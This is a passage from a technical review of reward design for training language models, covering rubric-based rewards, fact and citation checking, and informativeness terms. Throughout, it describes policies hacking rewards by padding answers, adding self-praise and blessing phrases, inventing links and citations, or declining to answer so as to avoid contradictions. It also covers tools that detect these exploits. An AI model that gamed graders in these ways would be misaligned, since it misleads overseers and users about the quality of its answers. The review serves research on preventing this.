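| 4 billion, ResearchQA | 63.2 → 41.6 | 62.6 → 47.0 | 63.4 → 43.7 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't prevent it. The best scores with and without dropout hardly differ, so a developer who could find the peak and stop training there would gain little from it. Most developers can't do that, so dropout is still useful to them, and it adds no grading work because the verifier marks the full list anyway.

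Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what matters. A rival method, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the current rollouts, also did worse, averaging 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard late in training. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that it concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

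Dropout is weaker when a rubric has near-duplicate criteria, because if three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, improved the outside scores in both subjects at every model size.

### Attacking the rubric before training

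Dropout does not change the criteria themselves, so it does not fix omissions. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find omissions before the policy exploits them. In their simplest example, a generated rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

The RubricArmor system automatically searches for bad answers that satisfy every criterion in a rubric. One model writes such an answer, and a separate judge confirms that its defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

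The researchers tested each rubric by counting how often it gave the better of two known answers the higher score. Accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly, 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. It was only 71.7% when a model described possible defects without writing the bad answer, so producing an actual answer that exploits the rubric seems important. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one set of questions.

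Policies trained on these rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered three policies and five measures from public tests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Those tests don't use the training rubrics, but they measure general answer quality, not whether the reward rose without an improvement in quality. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call their evidence on reward hacking indirect. It is mainly that the gains remained when the tests adjusted for length and formatting.

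More specific criteria don't always make a rubric harder to exploit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested 11 sets of generated rubrics against a model that tried to exploit them, and seven were exploited at least as often as one generic rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers. An attacker may learn exactly what to invent from a criterion such as "state the threshold". Rubrics by four of the strongest models were exploited less often than the generic one, but the attacker still succeeded against them 36% to 51% of the time. Rubrics built from a specification of the honest behaviour for each task withstood all 45 attacks. This suggests that the other rubrics lacked information about what an honest answer could support, and that adding more detail wouldn't supply it.

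### Revising the rubric during training

A policy's answers change during training, so criteria written for early answers may not fit later ones. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) therefore kept rewriting the rubric while they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write long answers with citations.

A model first wrote criteria for each question after reading search results. At every training step, GPT-4.1 read all the rollouts for a question, along with what their searches had found, and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that only certain rollouts had found, and others penalized bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word, which makes citations look accurate. The system then deleted any added criterion on which all the rollouts scored the same, and kept a limited number of those on which their scores varied most.

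Training raised the average on four tests of long answers from 53.9 to 65.6. Most of that gain didn't depend on revising the rubric. Removing the revisions lowered scores by at most 2 points, although the difference was growing as training went on. Search results helped in a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics. The average started at 54.7 and rose to 54.8 with one general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics written from a model's memory, and 56.7 with rubrics written after a search.

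The four tests used rubrics that people had written or checked, so they were independent of the training criteria but could also reward added material. Stronger evidence comes from short questions with known answers, where the average score rose from 58.0% to 61.3% even though this stage of training used only long-form questions. This result supports the training as a whole rather than the revisions specifically, because Shao and colleagues tested the effect of the revisions only on long answers. They also wrote 47 questions about genetic diseases with medical experts, and the trained model did much better on them than the original model with search, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the revisions either.

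*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) revises rubrics more cautiously. It replaces only the criteria that every rollout fully satisfies, because these contribute nothing to GRPO's advantages. In one case, eight video scripts all got full marks for including the elements a user had requested. Under the replacement criterion, scripts earned marks for an ending that explained the earlier clues. One script still got full marks. Another got none because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

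They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on requests for video scripts, and GPT-5.4 scored the results on 12 fixed measures.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.7 |
| *DR Tulu*'s method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| Replacements that reward a desired quality | 74.0 |
| Replacements that penalize an observed flaw | 75.8 |

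Penalizing flaws worked better, which fits the diagnosis that rubrics list too many things to include and too few to avoid. *DR Tulu*'s method may have done poorly because the adapted version had no search results to draw on and could discard added criteria that were still useful.

GPT-5.4 also wrote the replacement criteria, so its scores alone would be weak evidence. But Claude Sonnet 5 and human raters also preferred the revised-rubric policy in blind comparisons. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority preferred the revised-rubric policy in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric policy in 13. This is the only direct test of human preference among these remedies, but it was small, the raters weren't screenwriters, and scripts contain few facts that could be wrong. Gains on two other tests of writing and general tasks were modest, such as 8.34 against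 8.26 out of 10.

Other systems revise more of the reward. In *EvoRubric* (2026), the policy writes new criteria, and a frozen copy of the original model gives feedback on whether they are valid. It beat the strongest comparable method by 3.09 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 2.06 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also revises how the criteria are scored and combined. It reports less reward hacking, as well as better writing and roleplay according to three judges. These results suggest that a fixed rubric is a poor default for long training runs, but they rest mainly on scores given by models.

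### Detecting exploitation in a controlled setting

It is hard to test a method for detecting exploitation because nobody knows exactly when an ordinary run begins to go wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by creating the fault themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to an ordinary rubric score:

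$$r_{\text{training}} = r_{\text{rubric}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer shows a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main runs. The features are particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a specific format. The researchers record the two terms separately to see when the policy starts to get the bonus without improving the rest of its score.

The experiments tested each feature on instructions and on health questions, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. Blessing phrases were about as common in successful health answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the policy didn't exploit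 it until step 460. Early in training, a useful feature that a judge slightly overrates may therefore be more dangerous than an absurd one.

The damage appeared on tests that were not part of the training reward. The HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without an added bias, but fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. Scores on Arena-Hard, which uses a model to compare answers, sometimes did not fall.

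Wang, Hao and colleagues then built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and narrows down the starting point. Its six estimates were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from one run in which the format spread slowly. General coding agents were off by 198 to 420 steps, and monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six cases.

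The agent finds exploitation but doesn't correct it. Each run had a single planted bias that showed in the wording or format of the answers, which is easier to notice than an omitted fact or a plausible false claim. All six runs contained exploitation, so they don't measure how often the agent would report exploitation in a run that had none.

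## Checking claims and citations against documents

A scorer can't detect a plausible false claim from an answer's wording or format, so it has to look the claim up. The usual method comes from three tools for evaluating finished models. FActScore (2023) splits a generated biography into small factual statements and measures what share of them Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Google DeepMind, 2024) has a language model check each statement with Google searches, so it isn't limited to one encyclopedia. VeriScore (2024) also searches the web, but it extracts only verifiable claims and skips opinions and advice. Researchers later used scores like these as rewards.

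### One sentence through the pipeline

The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" is partly wrong, because her 1903 prize was in physics and she won the chemistry prize in 1911. To check such a sentence, a language model first splits it into claims that make sense on their own. A search tool then finds passages related to each claim, and a verifier compares the claim with those passages.

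| Claim | What the retrieved passage contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Birthplace: Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Date of birth: 7 November 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903 | Physics prize 1903, chemistry prize 1911 | Contradicted |

The last step turns the verdicts into a number. The evidence supports two of the three claims, so the factual precision is 0.67.

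Each step can go wrong. Suppose the first model splits the ending further, into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903" and "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry". Both are true, so the sentence now scores four out of four, and the false statement never reaches the verifier.

Extraction can also leave things out. The prompt that Chen, Asai and colleagues use to compute VeriScore excludes advice and instructions. In an answer about preparing for an operation, this would leave unchecked much of what the patient most needs to get right. The prompt would extract a statement about how anaesthetics work but not "stop eating at midnight", even if midnight is the wrong time.

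The search may miss the right page. If it finds no passage that gives Curie's birthplace, the claim that she was born in Warsaw is marked inconclusive. VeriScore gives credit only for supported claims, so it scores an obscure truth the same as a falsehood. A scorer can instead penalize only contradicted claims. Obscure truths then go unpenalized, but so does any invention that no page contradicts, such as a made-up name for Curie's childhood dog.

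Finally, the verifier may misread a good passage. If the passage lists prizes "in 1903 and 1911, in physics and chemistry", a weak verifier may pair 1903 with chemistry. Repeating the check doesn't help if the verifier makes the same mistake every time.

### One contradiction, no reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues avoid the splitting step altogether. Under their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR, a verifier reads the whole answer $y$ to question $x$ in one pass, next to a set of retrieved passages $C(x,y)$:

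$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if nothing in the answer contradicts } C(x,y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The verifier is instructed to accept paraphrases, reasonable inferences and background information that the passages don't contain. Omissions don't count as errors. The single pass scored answers two to four times as fast as VeriScore because VeriScore rereads documents for every claim.

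The training questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 picked out questions whose recorded replies contained checkable facts. The researchers then used each recorded reply as a Google query, stored up to ten of the resulting pages, and dropped questions with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search chose the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages, which requires far fewer resources than searching the web for every rollout. But because the pages were retrieved using the recorded reply, they may contain nothing to contradict the policy when it brings up something that reply didn't mention.

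In theory, this reward looks worse than factual precision. With a perfect verifier and complete documents, SHORT gets 1 and the other three sample answers get 0, so FULL gets the same score as INVENTIVE. Long answers are also less likely to pass in general. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with two claims passes 81% of the time and one with twenty claims passes 12% of the time.

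Two things counter this pressure. First, padding does not increase the binary reward. If an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises its precision from 0.8 to 0.9, but the binary reward stays at zero until the two false claims are gone. Second, under the KL penalty, the policy can usually gain reward with the smallest penalty by dropping or correcting the false claims and keeping the rest. This depends on the penalty's coefficient. In one comparison, the policy collapsed into short, uninformative answers with a coefficient of 0.001, and 0.003 prevented this. The main run with an 8-billion-parameter model still used 0.001, so a coefficient that prevents collapse in one set-up may not do so in another.

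The researchers also stopped a run early if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%. Their results for Qwen3-8B are below. The hallucination rate is the share of claims in long answers that the evidence doesn't support, averaged over two tests. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with another model's.

| Training | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
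| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Imitating its most factual answers | 60.9% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on more and less factual answers | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge's overall rating | 65.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The paper gives the drop from 61.9% to 37.5% as a 39.3% reduction. Training on the judge's rating made answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

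VeriScore came within about three points of Binary RAR on facts but did worse on usefulness. Its policy learned to write generalities and true statements that nobody had asked for, and its AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, Binary RAR had a clear lead on facts (37.7% against 46.9%), but VeriScore lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 3.3 points. The evidence that a continuous reward badly damages usefulness therefore comes mostly from one run. The comparison is also uneven because the VeriScore runs stopped after 1,000 steps and most others after about 2,000. The general tests used to decide when to stop also appear in the results, which inflates the scores of every method that passed them.

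Binary RAR worked best because it scored the answer as a whole and gave no partial credit. Neither feature was enough by itself. The policy still lost quality when VeriScore was converted to 1 or 0 with a cut-off at 0.5. When the same verifier rated whole answers from 0 to 10 instead of 1 or 0, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

In the biographies, training cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This is close to ideal, since nearly all of the reduction was in unsupported claims. It's also good evidence that the gain is real, because this test counts every unsupported claim as wrong, while the reward penalized only contradictions. But the trained model still wrote about five unsupported claims per biography, some of which may be inventions that no stored page contradicts.

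Answering "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns full reward. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was about the same as before training, so the model had kept its knowledge and become better at declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

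### A second test of both rewards

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained four models with the VeriScore reward and with Binary RAR, as baselines for a method of their own. They tested long answers on five benchmarks with a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims:

$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

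Here $S$ is the number of supported claims, $|A|$ is the total number of claims, and $K$ is the number of correct claims expected in that domain.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

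The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither has much effect on the two smaller Qwen models. The change of measure doesn't explain this. Removing false claims while keeping the true ones raises $P$ and leaves $R$ unchanged, so $F_1$ should rise. With the biography figures from Chen, Asai and colleagues and an illustrative $K$ of 20, the score would rise from about 0.35 to 0.51. On the same benchmark and with the same Qwen3-8B, Luo and colleagues measured 39.9 before training and 40.1 after.

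The second test didn't reproduce the large gain on this model. The evaluator was different (GPT-5), and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method, so it is too early to side with either paper. Both rewards clearly helped Llama, but it is unsettled whether the binary version is better than the continuous one.

Luo and colleagues' own method uses the same kind of fact-checking to make training examples rather than to compute a reward. They check the claims in each step of a model's reasoning against web pages and label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or weaken whatever came from unreliable steps, and the model learns to reproduce both the labels and the rewritten answer. On a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised average factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8%.

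Unlike a single reward for a whole answer, a label on a reasoning step shows where the error is. The method beat both rewards on all four models, but it used GPT-5, and VeriScore supplied both the labels and the final test.

### Checking only the weakest claim

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids checking every claim in an answer by looking for the worst one, since the answer has no errors if that claim is true. A second model, the critic, reads each answer and picks one claim that it predicts is false. A validator then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the answer gets 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these rewards.

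In a debate before a judge, a critic can win by being persuasive. This one can't, because the validator looks the fact up.

What the reward measures depends on how good the critic is. A critic that picked facts at random would give FULL a reward of 1 in 90% of cases and INVENTIVE in 50%, so the average reward would equal factual precision. A perfect critic would always find one of FULL's two errors, and the reward would become all-or-nothing, as in Binary RAR. Training moves the writer's reward from factual precision towards this all-or-nothing reward.

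The main experiment used biographies of people from Wikipedia, with 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The prompt fixed the number of sentences, which prevents the policy from simply writing less. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with eight sentences:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Factual precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
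| ArmoRM, a reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic and validator | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic matched exhaustive checking using less than a fifth as many checks. Its small lead in precision matters less, since exhaustive checking produced slightly more correct facts. Precision dipped at first, from 0.653 to 0.641, while the critic was learning which facts to check.

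In a further run with Qwen3-4B, the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. Precision ended at 0.607, below the starting model's 0.619, so the critic contributes nothing without a working link to the documents. In another Qwen3-4B run, they stopped training the critic, and the writer learned to avoid what the fixed critic tended to question. Its precision reached 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached against a critic that kept learning, but it stated fewer correct facts (17.8 instead of 21.6), so precision alone would favor the worse model.

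### When the model supplies the evidence

When a model cites its sources, the scorer doesn't have to search for evidence. OpenAI trained WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind trained GopherCite (2022) to support their answers with passages from web pages, so that human raters could check the answers. Reward designers now usually have a language model do this check.

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are supported by the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that bear on the claims they accompany. Suppose an answer has 20 claims that need a source and cites one source for each of 16 of them. If the sources support 12 of the claims and 15 of the citations bear on their claims, recall is 60% (12 of 20) and precision is 94% (15 of 16).

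Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRubric*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search for sources and write research reports. Their citation reward adapts the one from *DR Tulu*. A judge marks each claim for recall and precision, and a formula combines the two marks into a score from 0 to 1:

| Passage in the report | Recall | Precision | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, and the source supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
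| Cited, and the source supports most of it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cited, but the source is unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, although it needs a source | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, and needs no source | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scoring in the second row is generous because the judge's instructions allow a mark of "partially supported" even when a small part of the statement contradicts the source. A sentence that names the right medicine but the wrong number of hours before surgery could get two thirds of the points.

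Because of the last row, the policy can raise its reward by padding. The citation reward uses the average score over all passages, so a report with five supported and five unsupported claims averages 0.5. If the policy adds ten transitional remarks that need no source, and the judge scores each separately, the average rises to 0.75.

These averages make up 60% of the citation reward. The rest depends on whether each citation points to a document the model retrieved, whether citations are spread through the text, and whether the answer cites at least six distinct sources. The total reward is 50% rubric, 20% citations, 20% formatting and 10% for making enough searches, so about 12% of it depends on whether the sources support the claims.

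Zhu and colleagues make more use of documents, both in writing the rubric and in grading with it. A model divides a topic into ever narrower questions, keeping only those that retrieved documents can help answer, which produces a tree of about 55 nodes. A model then selects some of the tree's leaves, merges them into one training question and writes the criteria from the same leaves, so that the question asks for what the criteria cover. When the judge marks a factual criterion, it also receives the supporting document. This partly fixes a weakness of claim checking, because the judge can now use a document to identify missing information as well as false claims.

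To test the criteria directly, the researchers took 750 reports and altered three to five facts in each. The document-based rubrics scored the original higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs. Rubrics that a model wrote after seeing the question and searching did so in 86.8%. In short training runs on the same questions, the document-based rubrics also led to better reports, with an average score of 67.1 on three tests, compared with 63.3 for the other rubrics.

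Citations improved a great deal on a test of scientific questions, but mostly before reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After imitating 200 reports researched and written by GPT-5.1 | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised precision by 7.6 points and recall by 10.8, but we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the citation reward and how much from the rubric and the other rewards.

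### Citations in legal research

Lawyers depend on citations more than most readers do, and an invented one can do serious damage. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe models that Thomson Reuters trained for law, tax and journalism. While collecting training data, they found that every model they tried sometimes wrote a report from memory instead of using its search tools. A typical report of this kind contained about seven links, all invented, with plausible dates and headlines in their addresses.

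The researchers addressed this before reinforcement learning. They built pairs of responses to the same request, one that called a search tool and one that answered without searching, and trained the model to prefer the one that searched. They did not need a judge, because a program can check whether a model called a tool.

The reinforcement learning stage rewards several properties of citations separately. A validity reward is the share of cited authorities that exist in a database. An alignment reward checks that a case name and the link beside it lead to the same document, and another covers formatting. A diversity reward discourages the policy from citing one safe source over and over:

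$$D = \frac{\text{number of distinct sources}}{\sum_i \sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the answer cites source $i$. Three sources cited once, once and four times give 3/(1 + 1 + 2), or 0.75. The square root keeps the penalty mild, because a good legal memo may need to cite the leading case several times.

Unlike these rewards, a factuality reward tests whether sources support the text. It splits each paragraph into claims and compares them with the documents cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.1, one with an irrelevant source 0.05, and a contradicted one 0. An irrelevant citation scores lower than no citation, which discourages attaching random sources. A claim without direct support can still get full credit if it follows from other claims that the judge has verified. This suits legal argument, where conclusions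 often rest on several cited premises.

Chen, Parker and colleagues tracked these verdicts while training the smaller of their two models. The share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65%. Uncited claims fell from 13% to about 1%, mostly in the first half of training. Claims with irrelevant sources fell from 19% to 14%. Contradicted claims peaked at 9%, then fell back almost exactly to their starting level.

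The policy quickly learned to add citations and more slowly learned to choose suitable ones, but it didn't learn to misreport its sources less often. The researchers are reasonably reassured that contradictions didn't increase, but a claim that contradicts its own source is probably the worst kind for a lawyer to rely on. These verdicts also come from the same reward used to train the policy. On separate tests of general factuality, the finished model scored 61.1, compared with 58.8 for the model it was built from, a modest gain that reflects all of its training.

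The researchers test whether a judge is consistent enough to use before they train on it. They have it score the same answers several times and compare two kinds of variation:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\text{spread of average scores between answers}}{\text{spread of repeated scores for one answer}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the real differences between answers are no larger than the judge's inconsistency, so much of each update would be noise. The test can't detect consistent errors. For example, a verifier that always read the year of Curie's chemistry prize as 1903 instead of 1911 would do very well on it. The researchers therefore also compare judges with legal experts.

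### What a supported citation leaves open

Even a perfect verifier establishes only that a document supports a sentence. The document itself may be wrong or out of date. For example, *DeepRubric*'s general-knowledge corpus is a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. During training, a report that repeated an outdated population figure from that copy would earn full marks for its citation, while a report with the current figure might not.

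The source may also be unrepresentative. If nine trials find that a drug doesn't work and one finds that it does, a report can cite only the one and pass every check described above. A policy that chooses its own evidence has some incentive to do this, because a single clear result is easier to match to a source than a balanced account of ten trials. To prevent this, the scorer would have to look beyond the cited pages.

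*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for research reports. For claims that could change the verdict, its evaluator first opens the cited page and can then run a limited search of its own. It considers the quality of sources as well as whether they support the text, and evidence is one of five qualities it assesses. In one example, two reports cover Japan's older consumers. One estimates total demand up to 2050, and the other describes groups with different needs. Both could be fully supported and still leave a reader with different impressions of the market, so the evaluator also compares what each report contributes. It agreed with human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of reports. The benchmark tests finished systems, and running its evaluator on every rollout would be far more expensive than checking citations.

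A citation can be accurate but irrelevant to the question. In one of the *Thomson* examples, the search for a question about Scottish courts returned an official note on non-lawyers who help litigants. The note supports several clear statements about what these helpers may do, but it applies to England and Wales. An answer could therefore cite it accurately in every sentence and still misadvise someone in Scotland.

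To discourage this kind of material, the *Thomson* rewards include a judge's opinion of whether each claim is relevant and whether removing a sentence would change the advice. These judgments are useful, but they can't be checked against the cited documents, so that part of the reward again rests on opinion. Without it, PADDED would score very well if it cited a sound source for each of its true claims. Checking its citations can't reveal the key points it leaves out, because it contains no sentences about them.

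## Rewarding how much an answer tells the reader

When a reward only penalizes false claims, the safest course is to say less, because any extra claim might be wrong and leaving it out carries no penalty. Luo and colleagues tested existing methods that teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, and a score combining factual precision with the number of supported claims fell from 65.6 to 30.2 for Qwen3-8B and from 61.5 to 24.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. To prevent this, the reward has to increase with informativeness, meaning how much the reader learns about the question from the answer. The obvious measures, such as length and the number of claims, also reward padding.

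### Meta's three-part reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, at Meta, added two terms to factual precision in a reward they first published in August 2025:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbf{1}\left[\,y \text{ beats } y_{\text{ref}}\,\right]$$

Here $F$ is the number of supported claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer from the model before training. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the added terms count.

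Each term blocks a different way of raising the reward without answering better. The first, a slightly modified version of factual precision, penalizes invented facts. The extra 1 in its denominator is there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalizes very short answers. A single true claim scores 1/2, while fifty true claims score 50/51.

The middle term rewards detail, so the policy can't score well just by saying little. Because of the logarithm, each additional supported claim adds less to the term. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the second adds 0.041 and the fortieth adds 0.0025.

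The reward includes the last term because a policy can satisfy the other two with true statements about something else. In an early experiment, the researchers asked, "Who is Leon Wildes?" The policy answered that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of the attorney's work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and almost entirely true. In the extreme case, a model could give the same accurate encyclopedia article for every question. To discourage this, the original model writes its own answer, compares it with the policy's, and awards the point if the policy's is better.

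VeriScore checks each claim against search results, so the first two terms are based on documents, while the comparison is based only on a judge's opinion. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training, but the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

Rewarding detail also increases the incentive to include doubtful claims. For an answer like FULL, with 18 supported claims out of 20, the precision term alone makes adding a claim raise the expected reward only if that claim has more than an 86% chance of being supported. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, that threshold falls to 77%.

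### The best result did not use the detail term

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several settings and averaged the results over six tests of long factual answers. GPT-4o determined the win rate by comparing each model's answers with those of the starting model.

| Reward | λ | μ | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
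| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main result, a hallucination rate 23.1 points lower and 23% more supported claims, comes from the run with $\lambda$ at zero, so the detail term did not contribute to it. Adding that term without the comparison raised both precision and detail, giving the highest precision in the table and the second-highest number of supported claims. But GPT-4o preferred these answers much less often, and the run had the lowest win rate, because the policy had filled its answers with general truths that had little to do with the question. Precision and detail alone are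 therefore not enough to judge whether answers have become more useful.

The precision-only run is also surprising, since the number of supported claims went up. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say that rewarding precision alone usually makes answers shorter and less detailed. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped prevent that here.

Some of the gain in precision came before reinforcement learning. The model first learned to imitate its own most factual answers, which raised precision by 10.9 points but cut supported claims by a quarter. Adding DPO brought precision to 67.8%, almost as high as the final model's 68.1%, but the win rate was only 37.8%. Compared with DPO, the new reward mostly made answers more relevant and somewhat more detailed.

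The 54.4% win rate is an average over tests with win rates from 47.1% to 65.2%, and the study had no human raters. The result is reasonable evidence that the answers did not become less helpful, but weak evidence that they became more helpful.

### The sample answers under Meta's reward

The four answers about preparing for an operation show how much the weights matter. Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes, and the judge prefers FULL and INVENTIVE to the reference answer but doesn't prefer SHORT or PADDED to it.

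| Answer | λ = 0.1, μ = 0 | λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | λ = 0, μ = 0.1 (main setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.667 |
| FULL | 1.152 | 1.252 | 0.957 |
| PADDED | 1.293 | 1.293 | 0.927 |
| INVENTIVE | 0.716 | 0.816 | 0.576 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.1, PADDED leads FULL by about 0.14 before the comparison, so $\mu$ has to exceed 0.14 for FULL to come first, and Meta's 0.1 is too small. This fits the experiment, where that setting produced the most claims and a win rate below 50%. When $\lambda$ is zero, PADDED's lead is only 0.07, so a $\mu$ of 0.1 is enough to put FULL first.

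Even then, FULL wins by only 0.03. The group's average is 0.782, so training reinforces PADDED nearly as strongly as FULL until the weaker answers become rare. The order also depends on the judge recognizing that most of PADDED is irrelevant. If PADDED's length leads the judge to prefer it to the reference answer too, PADDED comes first again.

### Paying for key points instead of claims

A count of supported claims treats a fact about hospital architecture the same as the time to stop eating. *From Refuse to Richness*, by researchers at Peking University and the company Xiaomi, replaces the count with a list of key points for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list, and another model merges the two into one with at most 25 points, each marked as required or optional. Coverage is then

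$$C = \begin{cases} 0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if the answer misses a required point} \\[2ex] 0.8 + 0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if it covers them all} \end{cases}$$

where the answer covers $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional ones. If the list has no optional points, full coverage scores 0.8. Optional points earn nothing until the required ones are complete, so an answer can't use extras to make up for an important omission.

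The factual term, $G$, is 1 if a judge finds every factual sentence supported and 0 if even one is unsupported or contradicted. The researchers combined $G$ and $C$ in different ways and trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 questions, half of which came with a document to answer from. In the table, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the starting model.

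| Reward | Share of answers fully supported | Coverage | Coverage without the closed-book test | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 0.483 | 16.0 |
| Strict grounding: $G$ | 0.412 | 0.334 | 0.433 | 11.7 |
| General measures: $G + 0.1\log(1+F) + 0.1W$ | 0.308 | 0.418 | 0.545 | 19.9 |
| Grounding and key points: $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 0.258 | 0.480 | 0.628 | 23.0 |
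| Grounding, key points and comparison: $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W$ | 0.273 | 0.499 | 0.653 | 24.9 |
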